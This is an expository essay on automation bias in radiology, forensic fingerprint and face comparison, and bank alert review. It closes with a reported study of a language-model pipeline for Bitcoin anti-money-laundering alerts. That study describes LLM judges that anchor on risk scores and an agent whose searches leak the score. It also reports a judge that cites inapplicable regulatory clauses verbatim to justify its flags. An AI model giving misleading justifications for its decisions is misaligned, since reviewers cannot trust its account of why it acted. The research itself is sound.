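To find out why the AI did not help, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients both with and without it. They modelled each final answer in odds, as in the Bayes' rule calculation for the café:

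final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88

If both exponents were 1, the radiologist would give each source full weight. Suppose she puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's result is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Giving both sources full weight would bring her to even odds, or 50%. With the estimated exponents, she reaches only about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

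Underweighting alone cannot explain why the AI made some answers worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up with a better answer. Radiologists also double-counted evidence. In the best-fitting model, they act as if the AI's probability were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Double counting can lead a radiologist to change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, she sees a hazy patch and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. She raises her estimate because 30% is higher than 10%. But the AI's 30% already reflects the hazy patch and is lower than her own figure, so she should probably lower her estimate.

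Agarwal and colleagues grouped the assessments by what a person who ignored this overlap would do, then measured how seeing the AI's estimate changed the radiologists' errors (on a scale from 0 to 1).

| A person who ignored the overlap would move | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| in the right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| in the right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
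| in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

These changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is why there was no improvement on average. The AI helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range.

A low weight may even limit the damage from double counting, because the repeated evidence then has less influence. The low weight is still not harmless. In another version of the model that allowed for the overlap, the AI's exponent was still only 0.53, although this version fitted the data less well.

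Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually used the AI. The best plan sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its answer. Even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, radiologists take part in only about half of the cases, and in most of those they work without the AI. Bono's advice to let the AI close the emails it clears follows similar reasoning. The best plan for radiology would change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's answer properly with their own reading.

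### Why the results differ

The weights 0.44 and 0.26 are on different scales. The first splits the influence on a percentage between two estimates, so 0.5 means equal influence. The second compares the use of evidence with full use, so the standard is 1. The same doctor could have both weights.

The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining difference from the mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues reported how accurate radiologists were when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and giving a wrong suggestion any weight does harm. Agarwal and colleagues looked at all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and radiologists would have done better to give it more weight. A radiologist who gives a good AI too little weight on average can still make particular mistakes by following it. The joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools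 in Radiology*, from five radiology societies, names both over-reliance and the rejection of algorithmic advice as problems.

The displays differed too. A radiologist can adopt a suggested BI-RADS category as it stands, but she still has to decide what to do with a probability of 35%. The mammogram readers had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Agarwal's radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and knew that it used only the X-ray, which may have given them a reason to rely on it less. None of the experiments varied these features separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

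If experienced doctors give an AI less weight, they will follow less of its advice, both good and bad. Agarwal and colleagues report that experience does not reliably predict which radiologists gain from the AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists gained more if they judged their own skill accurately. A bank's senior investigators won't necessarily use a score well just because they are less likely to copy it.

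### Judging first and seeing the AI afterwards

One possible remedy is to have doctors record their judgement before they see the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight saw them only after giving their own, which they could then revise. The AI showed a confidence figure for every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle.

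| | AI shown at once | First judgement, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 s | 139 s |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

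Judging first reduced agreement with the AI (p = 0.04), both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups. Like the card-fraud analysts, both groups were less accurate than they would have been if they had always answered "no". That answer would have been right 93% of the time, because only 7% of the findings were present.

The red triangle provides a sharper test of anchoring because it added no information to the confidence figure, which radiologists could already see. Those who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. In the group that judged the images first, the share rose only from 25% to 40%. Most of that 15-point rise must come from the images, because this group later added only 47 of the roughly 1,160 findings that the AI flagged. The 13-point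 difference between the two groups' rises is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the first group's full 28-point rise. A bank that labels a score of 69 "medium" and a score of 70 "high" may create a similar jump.

The AI influenced radiologists less on serious findings. When it flagged something that needed immediate care, radiologists who saw its output from the start marked the finding in 67% of their answers, compared with 65% for those who judged the image first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the serious findings. They chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

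### What a first judgement costs

The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. They should have given the AI's answers more weight. Their final answers were 90% accurate, against 94% for the AI, and still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so one side was right in every disagreement. These figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 7.5% of all findings and the radiologist alone on about 3.5%. The radiologists therefore rejected the AI's answer on nearly 800 findings where it matched the expert panel's.

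The same calculation for the other group gives about 6% and 3%. Judging first led radiologists to resist wrong advice slightly more often and ignore good advice somewhat more often. The difference between the groups is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but ignoring good advice is clearly a real drawback. People dislike reversing their decisions, and the radiologists may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

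They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. An organisation that asks for a first judgement to make people more careful could instead make them more attached to their own view.

The study found little difference in average review time: 189 seconds when the AI estimate appeared at once and 191 seconds when it appeared later. But participants worked at very different speeds, so the margin of error on that difference is over 80 seconds either way. The study therefore can't rule out that making a first judgement before seeing the estimate adds a minute to a three-minute review.

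*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. The study showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a note of the AI's confidence. Others had to make a first decision before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

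Taken together, the three designs that delayed the suggestion reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing it immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so a design that works on average may do little for those who most need it. The participants' task, choosing a healthier dinner ingredient, is very different from investigating a bank account, but this kind of experiment can test more designs than a study that requires scarce experts.

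Results are mixed on whether it helps people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with lay people in which judging first improved predictions marginally, and another, which some of them ran, in which it made no detectable difference. Of Agarwal's 68 radiologists, 35 assessed each patient without the AI before seeing its answer, and the other 33 read the same patients in separate sessions. The researchers combined the two groups' data, so the estimated weights do not show whether judging first changed how radiologists used the AI.

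In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms, then saw the AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They changed the category about as often because they noticed a finding they had overlooked as because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Changing the category can improve a diagnosis, but changing only the confidence may just make a doctor feel better about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, describes a tension between careful thought and frustration, and cautions that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

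Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's estimate makes errors easier to trace, even when it doesn't improve decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues could exclude such cases because they had each participant's earlier answer. An organisation that records first judgements can do the same, and can also see how often its staff reject good advice.

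### From images to alerts

Investigators also work under time pressure, but they usually have a pile of alerts to finish, whereas the pathologists had 10 seconds for each timed image. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pathologists also face a caseload rather than a countdown. People with a caseload can choose where to save time, so an investigator may also use the score to decide which files to skim. The experiment could not show this because everyone had the same time limit for each timed image.

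Bank investigators get less feedback than doctors do. A pathologist who doubts an estimate can count the cells. Radiologists find it harder to check an estimate, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. Investigators seldom find out how their cases end, so they have even less chance to learn when to give a score more weight than their own reading, a skill that Agarwal's radiologists lacked.

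The medical researchers also had better answers to check the doctors' readings against. The tumour images had cell-by-cell annotations that at least one pathologist had reportedly checked. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by five specialists, and Fogliato and colleagues used the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who worked independently. A bank usually has one investigator's disposition, which the score may already have influenced.

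A bank could build a better standard by having several experienced investigators review each alert in a sample without seeing the score or each other's answers. One reviewer per alert would not be enough, because even experts can disagree. The radiologists who labelled the dog X-rays agreed only moderately on the images in the experiment (a kappa of 0.44).

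## Fingerprint and face examiners given a ranked list

At the European bank, the order of the alerts could have revealed a hidden score. Police fingerprint examiners also work from a ranked list. To identify a mark from a crime scene, they search a database with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which lists perhaps 10 or 20 similar prints from known people. The most similar print comes first, and each has a score beside it. The examiner compares each print with the mark and reports a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

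### Moving the true match

Dror and Wertheim tested whether a candidate's position in the list affects the examiner in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011; journal version 2012). They gave 23 working examiners lists for 160 marks of medium or low quality, which made 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The examiners thought this was ordinary casework, so they had no reason to be unusually careful. About half the lists did not include the true match. In the others, the researchers put it at the top, just below the top, well down the list or last. Different examiners received the same mark with its match in different positions, so any difference between positions should not be due to the prints.

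| Place of the true match | Share that examiners missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% (241 of 920) |
| Second or third | 28.3% (86 of 304) |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% (95 of 304) |
| Last | 26.3% (80 of 304) |

A miss here means that the examiner excluded the true match or called it inconclusive. The counts follow from the published percentages.

Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was listed first than when it was listed anywhere lower, even last, where the recorded time also included submitting the finished list. They missed 26.2% of the true matches listed first and 28.6% of those listed lower, but this 2.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it is unclear whether position also affected their verdicts.

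Dror and Wertheim argue that place did matter when examiners worked quickly. They fitted a model for the log-odds of a miss (the natural logarithm of the odds):

match in first place: log-odds = 0.62 − 0.31 × log(time)

match lower down: log-odds = 1.97 − 0.59 × log(time)

The paper gives no unit for time, but judging by its figures, the unit seems to be seconds. If so, an examiner who spends 30 seconds on a comparison has a 39% chance of missing the match when it is first on the list and a 49% chance when it is lower. At five minutes, the chances are 24% and 20%, so being first no longer helps.

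The model is weaker evidence than the comparison of list positions, because the examiners chose how long to spend on each candidate and the match's position influenced that choice. An examiner who usually spends longer on the first candidate may hurry only when the match is obvious. Quick comparisons at the top of the list would then involve easier prints than quick comparisons further down, and would produce fewer misses for that reason alone.

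The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates in the first two places. Only 12 remain if we exclude lists where an examiner marked more than one match, probably by mistake. The researchers moved only the true match, so the wrong candidates near the top were presumably still the most similar ones. Similar prints are easier to mistake for a match wherever they appear. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners picked a wrong print near the top when the true match was lower in the same list. That happened four times in the 20-candidate lists, but all four were in lists with more than one marked match.

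Two further experiments gave mixed results. In one, the researchers shuffled which prints went with which scores, and the odds of a miss rose by about half (p = 0.004). Shuffling usually gave the match a lower score as well as a different place in the list, so either change could have caused the extra misses. In the other experiment, which varied both order and scores, the match's place in the list affected neither misses nor the time examiners spent, though they spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

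Spending extra time on the first candidate is not necessarily a mistake. In ordinary casework, most matches that AFIS finds are at the top of the list. In the first experiment, half of the matches were lower, so the examiners' usual habit no longer helped. They might have spread their time more evenly if they had known about the change.

### A verdict shown with a pair of faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of showing people a verdict instead of a rank in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed 343, after excluding those who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs. Each person looked at 12 pairs of photographs and judged whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the photographs, while others also saw a label supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same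 person" for half of the people who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

| | No label | "Same person" | "Different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a pair that did match | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Accepted a pair that did not match | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
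| Criterion | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". The hit rate is the share of matching pairs they accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matching pairs they accept. With *z* converting each rate to a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

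criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower criterion means a person accepts a match more readily. The "same person" label lowered the criterion compared with the "different people" label, while the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. Howard and colleagues conclude that volunteers examined the faces as well as before but needed less resemblance to call them the same. If so, telling reviewers to look harder would not remove the label's influence.

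The effect was modest. The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale, although Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step, which is true around the middle of the scale. Labels from humans and from computers had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). A bank therefore can't assume that staff who say they distrust its model are unaffected by it. In a follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that labels swayed people more when masks hid part of the face, which suggests that reviewers rely more on a displayed verdict when they can see less for themselves.

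### Confidence scores and lists of faces

Police also search databases for faces, and the software may show a confidence score beside each candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 lay people a photograph of a robber and photographs of three candidates, all presumably innocent. They assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84 without regard to which face received which score.

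Participants rated the candidate scored 98 as most like the robber, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. But the 110 who picked someone were split almost evenly, with 34.5% choosing the candidate scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84. As with the altered COMPAS scores, the number had a more visible effect on ratings than on decisions. The first face always had the 98 and the last always had the 84, so the order of the faces may explain some of the difference in ratings.

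A sentence of background influenced participants more than a number did. In a second task, 51% of those who picked someone chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, about twice the share who chose either of the other two. The tasks used different faces, so they don't directly compare words with numbers, but a bank that removes the score and leaves "previously reported" on the screen may have removed the weaker influence.

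Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, give a reason to keep showing reviewers the score. Only 10% of their 160 face pairs were mismatches, and the system they used judged every pair correctly. Participants judged each pair alone, then again after seeing the system's actual output, which was a similarity score in one experiment and only "match" or "mismatch" in the other. The two groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Reviewers can tell from a score close to the cut-off that a case is uncertain, which a bare verdict doesn't show. The groups came from consecutive experiments rather than random assignment, so the difference is only suggestive. Nobody in either group matched the system's perfect record, although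 they all knew it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

Italian police software lists 50 faces with a percentage beside each, and officers are sometimes told to ignore the percentages. There is reason to doubt that they can. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the Italian display, with percentages shown, hidden, or shown with an instruction to ignore them. The software ranked the faces by similarity in every case. If participants saw the faces in that order, they could still tell each face's rank out of 50 when the percentages were hidden.

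### Evidence first, then context

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. An automated fingerprint search (AFIS) had returned Mayfield's print, which was remarkably like the one from the scene, and a later review attributed the error to both the resemblance and confirmation bias. An examiner who has seen a clear reference print can start to find its features in a smudged mark, then treat those features as proof of a match. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear procedure partly because of this circular reasoning.

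Forensic scientists call the remedy linear sequential unmasking. Together with the usual safeguards around it, it works like this:

1. Someone outside the comparison removes irrelevant information, such as the suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the mark alone and records its features.
3. She then sees the reference print and compares the two. She may revise her earlier notes only within set limits, and she documents every change, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains.
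4. Other relevant information follows in a planned order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the criteria: the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items come first.
5. Another examiner repeats the work without knowing the result.

The Dutch national police follow most of this, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). The person who starts the search does not assess its results. Examiners see no names and do not handle marks from their own region. After a possible match, two more examiners analyse the mark independently, and each sees the reference print only after finishing that analysis. If they disagree, three others may take over, and if those three also disagree, the most cautious opinion prevails.

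The candidate list still showed the score. Gibb and Riemen write that the police were considering removing the score and shuffling the candidates, but wanted more research first. Both changes are necessary to hide the ranking, because anyone could use the scores to put a shuffled list back in order, and removing only the scores would leave the system's top candidate in first place.

### Objections to hiding the order

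The main objection is that a good ranking saves work. Suppose 95% of the matches that AFIS finds are in first place, as Gibb and Riemen imagine, and the rest are spread evenly over places 2 to 20. An examiner who may stop at the first match needs about 1.5 comparisons on average to reach it in a ranked list:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.5

In a shuffled list, an examiner needs 10.5 comparisons on average to find the match. But most searches find no match, and those take 20 comparisons in any order. In a laboratory that requires examiners to compare every candidate, shuffling adds no comparisons. It might even prevent misses, since Gibb and Riemen worry that examiners who expect the match in first place will skim the others. Dror and Wertheim say that removing the ranking would be simple but that nobody has shown it would be an improvement, because the ranking may help accuracy more than the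 bias it causes hurts accuracy.

Stewart and Kukucka respond to a related objection that context often leads examiners to the right result. They argue that an examiner who relies on context adds no expertise of her own, and that a court may then count the same context twice. This argument is more persuasive for a witness, who must supply independent evidence, than for a bank investigator, who must combine everything the bank knows. It supports hiding the score from the investigator while she assesses the file, but not from whoever makes the final decision.

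Revealing context later does not always limit its effect. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports an experiment on deaths from a single gunshot wound, in which participants abandoned the conclusions they had drawn from the autopsy once they learned the circumstances. The order of the information made little difference. An autopsy may give little evidence of whether such a death was suicide or homicide, so changing the verdict could be reasonable. Recording the first opinion still lets a later reader see how much of the verdict rests on context. In medical trials, having doctors judge before seeing an AI's answer had a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks.

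*Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, finds it unclear how investigators could work this way at a crime scene, where someone has to tell them why they are there. This is easier with an alert on a screen, because software can withhold a field until the investigator saves her notes.

Advice from one task may also fail in another. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing faces one at a time, as in eyewitness line-ups, to stop people choosing the most similar face when none is a good match. But Naser and colleagues, who used long lists, found that when the target was absent, people wrongly picked someone less often if they saw many faces together.

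### What a sorted queue gives away

In the earlier example, 115 of 1,000 alerts scored high. If the bank hides the scores but sorts the alerts by them, an investigator who knows the sorting rule and roughly how many alerts score high can tell that any of the first 115 has about a 17% chance of being reportable, while any later one has about 3%. She would get the same information from seeing which alerts were labeled "high". She can also learn the sorting rule on her own, by noticing that the stranger cases come in the morning.

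Shuffling the riskiest batch hides the risk scores better if the batch also contains ordinary alerts. The bank could mix the 115 high-scoring alerts with 115 chosen at random from the rest and send out those 230 first. Each would then have about a 10% chance of being reportable, and investigators would learn nothing more from its place in the batch. If the team reviews 50 alerts a day, the last high-scoring alert might wait almost five days instead of a little over two. Adding more ordinary alerts would hide the scores better but lengthen the delay. The bank would also have to remove other clues, such as a queue named "priority", a shorter deadline or a rule that sends high scores to senior staff.

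A fingerprint list contains at most one true match, so an examiner who finds it has good reason to doubt the remaining candidates. An investigator who finds one reportable alert in a queue learns little about the next. But if the queue is sorted by score, investigators always reach the low-scoring alerts late in the day or week, when they may be tired. They could then review these alerts less carefully without thinking about the score.

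A bank can measure both effects using the fingerprint study's design. It would move a small random share of alerts to a different part of the queue and record how long investigators spend on them, which documents they open and what they decide. It could also ask investigators to guess each alert's score band after they finish, to test whether the order reveals the score. Some will guess well from the file alone, so the bank should compare their guesses with those of colleagues who receive the same alerts in random order.

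## A language model reviewing cryptocurrency alerts

A bank investigator may now open an alert that software has already investigated. Bretton AI's *AI agents for financial crime compliance*, a supplier's marketing page, advertises agents that collect evidence on an alert from several systems and draft a full report for review. An agent is a language model (an AI that reads and writes text) that can run searches and use other software. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* names Robinhood and Mercury as clients of the supplier and describes a mandatory human review before any final decision. OpenAI publishes sample code for an anti-money-laundering agent with an analysis step and an optional drafting step.

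If the agent receives the risk score, the score may influence which records the agent collects and what it writes about them. The investigator could then get a biased file even if her screen never shows the score.

In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in a pipeline that monitors Bitcoin payments. They tested only the software, not human investigators. Their data came from Elliptic++, a public collection of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions labelled illicit, legitimate or unknown.

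### From detector to verdict

The pipeline handles a transaction in six steps:

1. A detector gives the transaction a risk score from 0 to 1. A second model scores the wallets (roughly, the Bitcoin accounts) linked to it.
2. An evidence-gathering agent, which receives the scores, looks up the transaction and its neighbours. It can take only a limited number of steps.
3. Another agent searches six regulatory documents for relevant clauses.
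4. A language model acting as judge receives the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and decides whether to flag the transaction.
5. A checking gate cancels the flag if the clauses the judge cited do not support it. The gate receives the clauses but no evidence about the transaction's behaviour.
6. A fixed override rule flags the transaction, whatever the judge decided, if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

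The pipeline also requires a transaction score of at least 0.70 before it escalates a flagged transaction for a SAR. The judge and this fixed rule therefore both receive the same score, and either could be responsible for the outcome.

### The same evidence with a different score

A language model is easier to test for a score effect than a person is, because it can process identical evidence many times with only the score changed. An investigator who gets the same file twice will probably remember it.

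Chaughule and colleagues ran each of 76 bundles of evidence twice, once with a score of 0.10 and once with a score of 0.90. They switched off the gate and the override to test the judge alone. Twenty-four bundles described real Bitcoin transactions, 24 were cases with known answers under an invented policy, and 28 were written cases covering 14 patterns of laundering. The written cases came in matched pairs that differed only in the decisive facts, so that one case broke the rules and the other complied.

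The researchers tested four models as the judge, with two prompts. Under the pipeline's own prompt, the judge had to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. A neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table gives the score effect in percentage points. Here, that effect is the share of cases flagged at a score of 0.90 minus the share flagged at 0.10.

| Model used as judge | Written cases, pipeline prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin transactions, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin transactions, neutral prompt |
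|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the pipeline's usual judge) | +96 | +48 | +100 | +57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +15 | +5 | +100 | +100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +86 | +9 | +100 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +42 | +10 | +100 | 0 |

With the pipeline's prompt, every model flagged all the Bitcoin transactions at a risk score of 0.90 and none at 0.10. Part of this effect came from the prompt's instruction to follow the score's tier. But with the neutral prompt, the effect was just as large for Llama 70B and still 57 points for the pipeline's usual judge. Qwen 14B had no score effect with the neutral prompt, but only because it never flagged a Bitcoin transaction.

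Besides the risk score, the models had little Bitcoin evidence they could interpret, because Elliptic++ describes transactions with anonymous features, which are columns of numbers without meaningful names. If a judge can interpret only the score and must answer yes or no, the sensible policy is to flag transactions that score above some cut-off. This policy produces a score effect of +100 whenever the cut-off lies between 0.10 and 0.90.

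The detector was also fairly good. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning a randomly chosen illicit transaction would score higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one about 87% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had adjusted the detector using the true share of illicit transactions in each period, which a bank would not know. Chaughule and colleagues still accept that relying on such a detector is not irrational when the features are unreadable.

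The written cases are better evidence of a fault, because the judge had readable facts to check the score against. When a clear violation came with a score of 0.10, or a compliant case with a score of 0.90, the pipeline's usual judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls. Qwen 14B did so in 42% and Llama 70B in 16%. In a human reviewer, this would count as automation bias. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, and several of the violations closely paraphrase the clauses they break, so a real file would probably be harder to judge.

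Better prompts helped a lot on the written cases, but they may not work in general. Chaughule and colleagues cite an experiment by Lou and Sun in which language models stayed anchored on a number even when told to ignore it or to reason step by step.

### Why hiding the score did not repair the judge

The researchers also redesigned the pipeline so the judge received no scores. The wallet rule ran separately. The pipeline sent a case to a person if the judge and the rule disagreed or if the gate found a flag unsupported.

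They compared the two designs on 120 cases. Eighty were legitimate transactions, half with scores above 0.5 and half below. The other 40 had links to wallets with illicit activity, but only eight of those transactions were themselves illicit.

| Judge | Flagged: legitimate, high score | Flagged: legitimate, low score | Flagged: illicit | Legitimate cases sent to a person | Illicit cases sent to a person |
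|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, score shown | 86% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 8B, score hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, score shown | 57% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen 14B, score hidden | 72% | 37% | 75% | 73% | 100% |

Without the score, Llama 8B flagged all 120 cases. In another test on the same cases, it flagged none at scores of 0.1 or 0.3, 15% at 0.5, and all at 0.7 or 0.9, so a missing score had the same effect as a high one. A bank using this model with the score hidden would have to review every case by hand.

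Qwen 14B did somewhat better with the score hidden, because all eight illicit transactions reached a person. But 73% of the legitimate ones did too, up from 57%. Eight transactions are also too few to show that the model could recognise illicit activity. Among the 40 cases with links to illicit wallets, it flagged 75% of the illicit transactions and 62% of the legitimate ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

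Qwen 14B also continued to flag legitimate transactions with high scores about twice as often as those with low scores, although it no longer received the score. Chaughule and colleagues traced this to the evidence-gathering agent, which had received the score and left signs of it in the file.

To test for such signs, the researchers ignored each file's content and measured only its shape, using 14 features. The most useful were the number of wallets the agent had looked up, the number of errors from its tools and whether it had run out of steps. From these features, they could predict whether a transaction belonged to the high-scoring or low-scoring group with an AUC of 0.80, which means that, given one file from each group, they would pick out the high-scoring one about 80% of the time. When they shuffled the group labels, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance.

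The AUC does not prove that the agent searched differently because of the score. A transaction with many linked wallets might both score higher and need more lookups. The file's shape would then predict the score even if the agent had never received it. Shuffling the labels rules out chance but not this explanation. Researchers could test whether the score itself changes the search by running the agent twice on the same transaction with different scores, as they did with the judge.

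The search for regulatory clauses, which depended on the score's tier, provides more direct evidence. On the written cases, the pipeline's queries found 14% of the clauses specific to the case, while queries built from the facts found 52%. The pipeline's queries also returned the same clauses for a violation and its compliant twin, so the judge could not have used them to tell the two apart.

The same thing could happen at a bank. Suppose an agent receives the café's alert with a score of 91. It might run several press searches on the owner, look up every counterparty and reach its step limit before opening the folder with the council's letter. With a score of 6, it might check the account history once and stop. The investigator would get a thick, worrying file in the first case and a thin, reassuring one in the second. As with a sorted list, she might guess the score from what she receives.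 Even if she didn't, the file would be missing the council's letter, so she couldn't take it into account.

A bank could reduce this risk by having the agent gather evidence before it receives the score, basing its queries on the facts of the alert. The agent would then spend about the same effort on every alert, which takes more work than searching harder only when the score is high. Alternatively, the bank could require a minimum set of documents for every file and use the score only to decide how much further the agent looks.

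Hiding the score also does not make different agents collect the same evidence. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tracing money through 24 real cases on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network. In the case on the hack of the Bybit exchange, models with similarly precise final answers kept substantially different sets of transfers.

### Which part of the pipeline made the decision

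In the complete pipeline, the judge had little influence on the final flags. Chaughule and colleagues measured each component's influence with a Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit among contributors. They calculated the chance of a flag with every combination of components switched on or off. A component's credit is:

credit = average change in the chance of a flag when the component is switched on, over every order of switching the components on

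With the usual judge, the pipeline flagged a case 58.7% of the time on average. The credits account for that figure, apart from rounding:

55.4 (override) + 11.9 (judge) − 8.7 (gate) = 58.6 percentage points

The override rule therefore received about 94% of the credit. All of the judge's credit came from the 80 legitimate transactions, where every flag was a false alarm, and none came from the 40 cases with links to illicit wallets. The gate's credit was negative because it cancelled most of those false alarms.

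This explains why a score that fully determined the judge's verdict barely changed the final flags. Across the scores tested, the share of cases flagged changed by only 3.7 points with Llama 8B as judge and not at all with Qwen 14B. The score had a much larger effect on escalation to a SAR. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased escalations by 32 points with Llama 8B through the fixed 0.70 requirement alone.

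The override also hid a fault in the judge. In the first runs, the software truncated long prompts because nobody had set a limit on their length. When the researchers reran the cases with a short limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them, yet the pipeline kept flagging transactions through the wallet rule. A bank that monitored only the number of flags could have missed the failure.

The override was not a good substitute for judgement either. The researchers tested the pipeline on 74 harder transactions that the detector had scored below 0.5. It flagged 12 of the 26 illicit ones and 18 of the 48 legitimate ones, all through the override. The resulting likelihood ratio of 1.23 would raise a 5% chance that an alert is reportable to only about 6%. The margin of error includes a ratio of 1, which would mean the flags carried no information. On a larger set of hard cases, a simple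 statistical model using ten features of the transaction network had a ratio of 3.19, compared with 1.80 for the wallet rule, so the data contained useful information that the pipeline missed.

The investigator's file contains the judge's explanation even when something else caused the flag. She might spend an hour checking an argument about regulations when the real reason was a wallet's risk score of 0.92. If she finds the argument weak, she still does not know whether the flag was wrong.

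Checking the citations would not necessarily help her. Chaughule and colleagues replaced the clauses in the written cases with clauses that did not apply. With the score hidden, the usual judge still flagged 90% of the violations. In 50 of its 123 flags on these altered cases, it quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as the basis for its decision. Llama 70B did so in 103 of 138. Every quotation passed the pipeline's citation check, which confirmed only that the words appeared in the source.

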